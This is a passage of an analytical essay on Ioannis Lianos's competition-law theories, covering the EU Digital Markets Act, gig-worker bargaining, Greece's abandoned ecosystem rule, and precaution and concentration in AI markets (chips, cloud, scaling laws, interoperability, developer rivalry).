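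The first gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024, and by May 2024 the Commission had designated seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. In April 2025 it fined Apple 500 million euros for preventing developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta 200 million euros for the advertising arrangement described earlier. Meta then agreed to give Europeans the option of less personalised advertisements from January 2026.

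If the Apple decision lets the invented developer send customers to its own website and take payment there at a cost of 0.5, the developer keeps 5.5 per copy instead of 3, and the platform has a reason to lower its fee. But the platform may respond by charging a commission on website sales, and a commission of 2.5 would bring the developer back to 3 per copy.

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre that tends to oppose such regulation, argues in *Steering in the Fog* that the Commission will inevitably end up setting the prices gatekeepers may charge for other ways of distributing apps. This is a serious problem for Lianos's distinction between regulating conduct and regulating rates, because a right to sell elsewhere is worth little if the gatekeeper can charge any price for using it.

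ICLE describes the DMA as a move from overseeing markets to ordering them. Under ordinary EU competition law, the Commission must show that a dominant company's conduct harms competition and ultimately consumers, and must consider the company's justifications. The DMA requires neither step, even for practices that can help or harm. For example, a parity clause stops a hotel listed on a booking site from offering its rooms for less elsewhere. The clause may keep prices up, but it also stops hotels from using the site to find guests and then taking the booking directly.

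ICLE also objects that "fairness" has no measure, so the Commission can always find a reason to intervene again. It argues that the satisfaction of business users has replaced the interests of consumers, and that competition policy has become a way to move rents from some companies to others. Lianos could accept much of that description, since he wants the law to consider how gains are divided, but the objection about measurement applies to his approach as much as to the DMA.

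The older method has drawbacks too. The Commission opened its case about Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010, decided it in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. A small rival could easily have closed in that time. Fixed rules are faster, and most are clearer to the companies that must obey them. The case for the DMA is strongest for simple prohibitions, such as the one on using sellers' private data, and weakest where someone must decide what commission is fair.

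Lianos's worry about geopolitics has turned out to apply to conduct rules too. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he believes discriminate against American companies.

### Collective bargaining by gig workers

A government can strengthen the people who deal with a platform instead of controlling the platform itself. Lianos takes this idea of countervailing power from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who was not very worried about big companies as long as others could organise against them. Lianos mentions unions of Google users, alliances of media companies and, most practically, unions of self-employed drivers and couriers.

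The ban on cartels hinders such unions, but in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice made an exception for the "false self-employed", whose situation is like that of employees, and held that they may bargain collectively. The case concerned minimum fees for substitute musicians in Dutch orchestras. Ireland changed its law in 2017 to help certain freelancers.

Lianos discusses a draft of the guidelines on collective agreements by self-employed people that the Commission adopted in September 2022. The guidelines place agreements by people who work alone through digital labour platforms outside the cartel ban. The Commission also says it will not act against some other self-employed people who bargain collectively with much stronger companies. But the guidelines don't oblige a platform to negotiate, and they don't bind national courts.

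A directive on platform work, adopted in 2024, addresses the problem through labour law. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees can bargain without risk under competition law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

Countervailing power depends less on a theory of fair shares than the other remedies Lianos considers, because the parties settle the share themselves. The result still depends on their relative strength, and a strong union and a strong platform could agree to pass the cost on to restaurants and customers. The remedy also does nothing for an app company with three employees, which the guidelines don't cover. If such a company joins other developers to resist the fee of 3, it may be taking part in a cartel. Lianos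 is unsure whether countervailing power would succeed, since it would need careful design.

### Polycentric competition law

Lianos's most ambitious proposal would change competition law itself. A "polycentric" competition authority would treat consumers as citizens too, who may care about privacy or the environment as well as prices. It would try to keep economic power from taking over other parts of social life, and it would work with other regulators. To support the idea, Lianos cites a 2019 report for the European Commission, in which three experts said that dominant platforms act as regulators when they set rules for their users and should use that power to promote competition.

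His main example is the German competition authority's 2019 decision against Facebook, which restricted how the company could combine users' data from different sources. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a competition authority may consider breaches of data protection law when it examines an abuse of dominance, but must cooperate with the data protection authorities.

While Lianos was its president, the Greek authority tried a similar approach with environmental projects. Tzifa (2022), in *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2021*, describes its planned "sustainability sandbox", where companies could propose green projects that might otherwise raise competition concerns. The authority could promise not to act against a project while it supervised the results. Zepos & Yannopoulos' *Competition law trends 2022* (2022) reports that a reform of the Greek Competition Act let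 the authority's president issue letters of comfort on urgent matters of public interest, particularly sustainability.

If competition law protects more values, companies can also cite more of them in their defence. Apple requires other companies' apps to ask permission before they track iPhone users, which protects privacy but makes it harder for those companies to sell advertising. In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple 150 million euros for how it applied this policy, though it accepted the policy's aim. Lianos says competition should guide authorities when values conflict. In this case that would favour the advertisers, even though Apple's policy protects privacy, which he also wants competition law to protect.

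### Greece's attempt at an ecosystem rule

Lianos chaired the committee that drafted the Greek reform, which gave him a chance to write his ideas into law. The reform's proposed Article 2A would have banned the abuse of power in an ecosystem of "structural importance for competition". The Hellenic Competition Commission presented the proposal as a complement to the DMA in a note to the OECD, *Competition Enforcement and Regulatory Alternatives* (2021). Under the article, the Commission would have had to explain what was wrong with the ecosystem, establish an abuse and identify the practices responsible.

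*Special competition rules on digital ecosystems* (2021), an independent account by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that a company would not need to dominate a market for the rule to apply. The authority would consider the ecosystem's economic strength, its access to users and data, and how much other businesses relied on it. The company could offer objective justifications, which the DMA largely rules out. The rule would not apply if users could choose from at least four independent and viable ecosystems. DLA Piper thought this threshold might seem arbitrary, and found no explanation for the number in the government's impact assessment.

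The app platform would probably have come under Article 2A, since there are only two large phone ecosystems. The authority would still have had to decide whether raising a fee from 1.5 to 3 was an abuse. According to Business Daily's *The crucial battle over supervision of ecosystems*, supporters also argued that Airbnb, Booking.com and Expedia could affect how Greek tourism revenue was shared even if they dominated no market and fell outside the DMA. Booking has since become a gatekeeper under the DMA.

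The government published the draft for consultation in August 2021. Before the bill reached parliament, sources told Business Daily that the development ministry had deleted the ecosystem provision. Later documents support this. In the Hellenic Parliament's text, the chapter on infringements adds an Article 1A, on invitations to collude and the signalling of future prices, and provisions on mergers follow directly. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2022* also describes Article 1A as one of the most important changes in the Act published in January 2022.

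The reason for the withdrawal is less certain. In his 2026 slides, Lianos blames opposition from a "telecom oligopoly" and business interests. At the time, he wrote on Twitter that the provision had nothing to do with telecommunications and that the draft left the telecoms regulator's powers intact, so its effect on telecoms was evidently in dispute. Telecoms companies may have had cause to worry, because the exemption required four ecosystems and Greece had only three main mobile operators. But the claim that their opposition caused the withdrawal comes from Lianos, who had drafted the provision and wanted it passed.

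## What the argument implies for the concentration of AI

Lianos's article in European Law Open went online less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it contains little about AI. Lianos writes there that platforms use the data they harvest to develop their own AI, which helps them predict what people will do. He warns that AI-assisted pricing could let companies manipulate consumers on an industrial scale, and suggests that rules on AI risks might also cover risks to competition. He does not examine the AI stack, the layers needed to supply AI, from chips, cloud computing and data to models and applications.

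Readers can extend Lianos's concepts to other cases, but he does not draw these inferences himself. For example, people whose corrections improve a chatbot look like heteromated users, and a company that controls scarce chips seems to hold a bottleneck. These similarities don't show that control of AI will become concentrated, a question Lianos takes up in his later work.

### Deciding without knowing the odds

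In *Synthetic futures and competition law* (2025), Lianos discusses AI together with quantum computing and synthetic biology. He gives these technologies four features, the same four that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, listed in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*:

- Asymmetry means that the technologies give a few actors great power, which states may struggle to contain.
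- Hyper-evolution means that they spread and improve very quickly, and that the advantages of scale and learning leave a small number of companies in control.
- Omni-use means that many industries adopt the same technology, so a change in one market affects others.
- Autonomy means that systems act without human direction, which makes their effects hard to forecast.

Lianos includes concentration in his description of hyper-evolution, so that description can't count as evidence for concentration. He uses it mainly to explain why competition authorities know so little about what is coming.

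Suppose a cloud company wants to buy a large stake in an AI developer, and the deal would save 30 million euros. If one in ten similar deals had caused 500 million euros of harm, the competition authority would face what economists call risk. The expected harm is 50 million euros, more than the savings, so the authority should block the deal. Under uncertainty, the authority knows that the developer might have become a rival to the cloud company but has no basis for estimating the probability. Under ignorance, it can't even list the possible outcomes, perhaps because the deal will affect products nobody has invented.

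Lianos argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works only for risk. It also tends to underrate rare but enormous losses, and harms that nobody can undo. For example, a market may tip when so many customers join one company that its rivals can't recover.

Lianos therefore turns to the weak version of the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a serious threat is not by itself a reason to do nothing. A strong version obliges regulators to act once a threat passes some minimum level. He wants measures to be proportionate to the threat and authorities to revise them as they learn more.

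### From chips to concentration

Lianos takes most of his account of the AI stack from reports by competition authorities, especially Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the US Federal Trade Commission. The stack starts with chips, where Nvidia dominates. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Developers who can't afford their own data centres rent computing power, mainly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and may have to pay "egress fees" to move their data elsewhere.

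Data could favour the same companies. Developers trained early models on text anyone could collect, but they may exhaust it. Those who own large private collections or can pay publishers will then have an advantage. Lianos doubts that synthetic data, which AI itself generates, can fill the gap, because models trained repeatedly on it can deteriorate. Korinek and Vipra are more hopeful. They say synthetic data is becoming more important and cite an estimate that it would make up about 70 per cent of GPT-5's training data.

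The argument about user feedback is weaker than the one about chips. Feedback may also create a snowball effect, in which a popular model yields more data, which improve the model and attract more users. But Lianos also quotes the CMA's observation that a model's performance is essentially fixed once training ends. A new chatbot user therefore helps others only if the developer later learns something from the conversations, whereas a new user makes a social network more useful immediately.

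Partnerships connect the layers. A cloud company that invests in a developer may ask for exclusive rights to the developer's models, or favour them in its own office software and search engine. Developers can impose conditions too. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI insisted in October 2024 that its new investors, including Nvidia, not invest in its rivals.

Lianos acknowledges that most of these worries come from conventional economic models of exclusion. An authority could pursue them without his theory of value extraction, and many of them would count as harm to consumers. He also reports the authorities' view that nobody can yet assess accurately how new models will affect competition. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, cautions that concentration alone doesn't prove market power, since an efficient company may simply have won more customers.

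The article deals only with threats to competition. Lianos sets aside AI's effects on democracy, the environment and labour's share of income, and any threat to human existence, though he says these may also call for precaution. Leaving out labour's share is surprising, because the division of income was central to his earlier case against the platforms.

### Precaution in competition law

According to Lianos, competition law has been precautionary before. The US Congress passed the Clayton Act in 1914 to stop monopolies in their "incipiency", before they had fully formed. In *Brown Shoe* (1962), the Supreme Court said that Congress had been concerned "with probabilities, not certainties". In the 1960s, authorities used this doctrine to stop mergers that raised concentration only moderately. They largely abandoned it from the late 1970s, as Chicago School economists turned attention to prices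 and output.

History also shows how competition law can go wrong. In 1966, the US Supreme Court ruled against a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had 7.5 per cent of local sales. Few economists would now say that shoppers needed protection from that merger.

Lianos finds milder forms of precaution in current law. Authorities protect potential competition, meaning companies that might enter a market but haven't yet. In the EU, they can act against a dominant company whose conduct is capable of excluding equally efficient rivals. They don't have to measure the effect, but it can't be purely hypothetical. They can also object to a merger because it may end a research project, even one that was unlikely to succeed.

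Precaution also changes how an authority weighs its mistakes. An authority can condemn harmless conduct, a false positive, or miss harmful conduct, a false negative. Michal Gal and Jorge Padilla, whom Lianos cites, argue that AI makes false negatives more harmful because it can strengthen the effects of exclusion and exploitation. AI could also make investigations cheaper, and both changes favour more intervention.

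Other tools are meant to give early warning. Authorities can scan for emerging threats, let companies try new business models in a supervised "sandbox", or have experts test a system for ways it might harm competition. The more severe tools are licences, compulsory audits and bans. For example, a 2024 bill in Congress would have made it automatically illegal for landlords to hire a company that coordinates their rents. It followed an outcry over RealPage, whose software used landlords' private data to recommend rents.

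Lianos thinks the authority's response should depend on what it knows. If it knows the possible outcomes and how likely they are, it should examine each case on its facts. If it knows the possible outcomes but not their likelihood, it can identify the more dangerous types of conduct and require companies to prove that their own conduct is safe. In the deal described above, it might presume harm, approve the investment only if it includes no exclusive rights, and review the deal again in three years.

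His third case is harder to accept. He would allow measures as strong as prohibition where there is no prior evidence about possible harms and containing them would be impossible or very costly. Yet he also adopts the economist Alan Randall's condition that precaution needs credible evidence of a threat. Without that condition, a company would have to disprove a danger that nobody had described.

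### Paralysis and innovation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle would require costly action on speculative evidence. Regulation creates dangers too, so a regulator who had to avoid every danger could neither act nor refrain from acting. Lianos replies that the authority should compare the risks on both sides and count the benefits lost through regulation as a harm. This comparison avoids the paralysis, but it brings back much of the cost-benefit analysis he wanted to replace, including the need to estimate roughly how likely each outcome is.

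Aurelien Portuese argues that precaution discourages innovation and makes the law less predictable. He proposes an "innovation principle" to balance it, under which authorities would consider innovation whenever they prepare or apply rules. Portuese formerly led competition policy work at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund.

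Lianos does not object to a weak innovation principle, but he rejects the idea that precaution and innovation are opposed. The benefits of a new technology are as uncertain as its harms, and an authority may protect innovation by keeping several lines of research open. He cares about the direction of innovation as well as its amount, and wants the public to have a say in it through forums of experts and laypeople.

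The argument about keeping options open is the best of these replies, but it doesn't settle individual cases. An authority that stops a large company from buying a start-up may save a future rival, but it may also deter investors who would have funded other start-ups in the hope of selling them. Companies can also try to avoid merger control by not buying the start-up. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its founders, in exchange for a licensing deal worth 650 million dollars. The CMA decided that this counted as a merger and then cleared it.

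### Scaling laws and interoperability

Lianos returned to concentration in December 2025 in *‘Scaling Laws’ and Interoperability as the Backbone of the Digital Economy*, written with the economists Economides and Makridis. They ask when the law should make companies open their systems to others.

Among AI researchers, "scaling laws" predict how much a model improves as it gets larger and is trained with more data and computing power. Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that ten times more computing power, used efficiently, cut a language model's prediction error by about 11 per cent. Each further improvement therefore needs a much larger investment than the last. Economides and colleagues use the term more broadly. They find "superlinear" returns, where doubling a system's scale more than doubles what it yields, in operating systems, cloud platforms and payments as well as AI.

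They attribute such returns to supermodularity, which Lianos defines in his slides as increasing two things together yielding more than the sum of increasing each separately. Suppose a better model would add 10 to an AI company's profit, a larger group of users would also add 10, and the two together would add 30. A company that already has the users would gain 20 from acquiring the better model, while a newcomer would gain only 10, so the company with the users can outbid the newcomer. If the model then attracts more users, the gap between them widens.

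Profits could still be superlinear despite the falling returns that Kaplan found, because a slightly better model might win a great many customers. But Kaplan's findings don't establish that they are, because that depends on how customers respond to small differences in quality, which prediction error doesn't measure.

Interoperability, the ability of different products to work together, would let rivals share the extra gain. Economides (2024), in *Interoperability in the presence of network effects*, distinguishes horizontal interoperability, between products at the same level, from vertical interoperability, between products at different levels. Letting a user move her saved conversations from one chatbot to another would be horizontal, while giving an independent chatbot access to a phone's microphone and screen would be vertical.

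Economides and colleagues would use interoperability to weaken the connections that entrench a company's power, while preserving those that support quality, safety and innovation. The duty to interoperate should apply where the connections arise, and lawmakers should consider the risk of splitting up a system that works well as a whole. They warn that opening a system can also create security and privacy risks and reduce the incentive to invest.

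The difficulty is that feedback from users both improves a chatbot and makes it harder for rivals to catch up. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) offers a possible dividing line. In its model, the market tips towards monopoly if the leader learns from users more than about 1.5 times as fast as its private advantage decays. Breaking up the leader would not help for long, because the parts would consolidate again, so the paper recommends making leaders share feedback data with rivals. An authority would first have to estimate both rates, and the leader would hold most of the information needed to do so.

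Interoperability could also worsen the division of gains that Lianos cares about. *From Centrality Discounts to Centrality Premia* (2026), a theoretical study of social networks, finds that platforms have less reason to offer well-connected users a discount when people on rival platforms can reach them too. Interoperability makes the network more valuable, but the platforms may keep more of that value. The result may not apply to chatbots, since people rarely join them to reach other users.

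### Rivalry among AI developers

The market for models has so far been more competitive than this theory might suggest. Vipra and Korinek's first draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (September 2023), described OpenAI's GPT-4 as having a clear lead. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons by users, the top model beat the fourth-placed one only about 58 per cent of the time. OpenAI had cut its price for a given amount of text by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, and xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding.

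Korinek and Vipra nevertheless expected pressure towards concentration. Training a model is a large fixed cost and running it is comparatively cheap, so a company with more customers can spread the training cost more widely. Spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled each year. In the published version, *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) say this could lead to natural monopolies, which are markets that one company can serve more cheaply than several.

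At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. Anthropic and Google each overtook OpenAI in the quality ratings for a time in 2024, but that November OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue. Being first helped the company keep its customers, even though its models did not stay ahead.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put downward pressure on prices. Several of the models that had passed the original GPT-4 by November 2024 were open-weight. By the ratings Korinek and Vipra cite, the top closed model would have beaten Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 only about 60 per cent of the time. A developer can't easily overcharge a customer who would accept a slightly weaker model. Meta could afford to give Llama away because it makes money from advertising.

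This pressure lasts only as long as someone keeps giving good models away, and Lianos notes that the authorities worry developers may close their models once customers depend on them. Running a downloaded model also requires chips and usually a cloud service, so open weights do little to reduce control of these lower layers.

Investors have paid heavily for the profits they expect AI companies to make in the future. In October 2024, they valued OpenAI at 157 billion dollars, some 50 times one estimate of the size of the whole generative AI market in 2023. Microsoft alone had invested close to 14 billion. Yet Korinek and Vipra report that, according to many observers, the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, without counting the cost of training them.

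It is natural to infer that this is a case of futurity, the valuing of a business by its expected profits. It is harder to tell where investors think the profits will come from. They may expect a future bottleneck, as Lianos's theory suggests, or they may expect AI to do so much valuable work that several competing developers can prosper.

For now, Lianos's idea of vertical competition fits chips better than models. Nvidia made a profit of about $73 billion on revenue of $130 billion in the year to January 2025, while many of the developers who depended on its chips were losing money. Part of that profit comes from the excellence of its products, and Google and Amazon now design their own chips. But Nvidia could not keep more than half its revenue as profit if it were under much pressure from rivals.

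### Whether the DMA should cover AI

The DMA applies to a fixed list of services, which includes search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing but has no category for AI models or chatbots. The DMA can still cover a chatbot that serves as a search engine or virtual assistant. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU in 2025, well above the DMA's threshold of 45 million. A company can also meet the DMA's test of financial size through a market value of 75 billion euros, so a developer could qualify because investors expect it to make large profits in the future.

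The European Commission asked for views on AI when it began reviewing the Act in July 2025. Lianos's work gives a reason to act early, because he says competition authorities often intervened in digital markets only after those markets had tipped. Korinek and Vipra accept that authorities want to avoid repeating this, but warn of "fighting the previous war". Rules written for app stores may suit a phone's built-in assistant, where the owner of the operating system controls access, but they are less suited to the market for models, where customers can often switch and the leader keeps changing.

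Many participants in the debate have money at stake. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, opposes widening the DMA to cover AI. ICLE, whose criticisms of the DMA also bear on AI, has received funding from Google. On the other side, OpenAI told the Commission in September 2025 that it had difficulty competing with entrenched companies, and asked for action to stop large platforms from locking customers in.

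The Commission can do much without amending the Act. In November 2025, it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. In January 2026, it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, uses. In the same proceedings, it is considering whether chatbot providers may receive the search data that Google must share.

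Such duties resemble the vertical interoperability that Economides and colleagues discuss, but the Act applies them less selectively than they recommend. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Contestability, innovation, security* (2026) criticizes the Act for imposing obligations on every gatekeeper without regard to proven need, and for not defining success. The paper says the Commission then overcorrects by dictating technical details, as in March 2025, when it named nine iPhone features that Apple must open to other companies. The institute is a Spanish think tank that receives money from the state and large companies.

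Ordinary competition law remains available where the Act doesn't fit. In December 2025, the Commission used it to open a case against Meta, which had changed WhatsApp's terms to keep out rival AI assistants.
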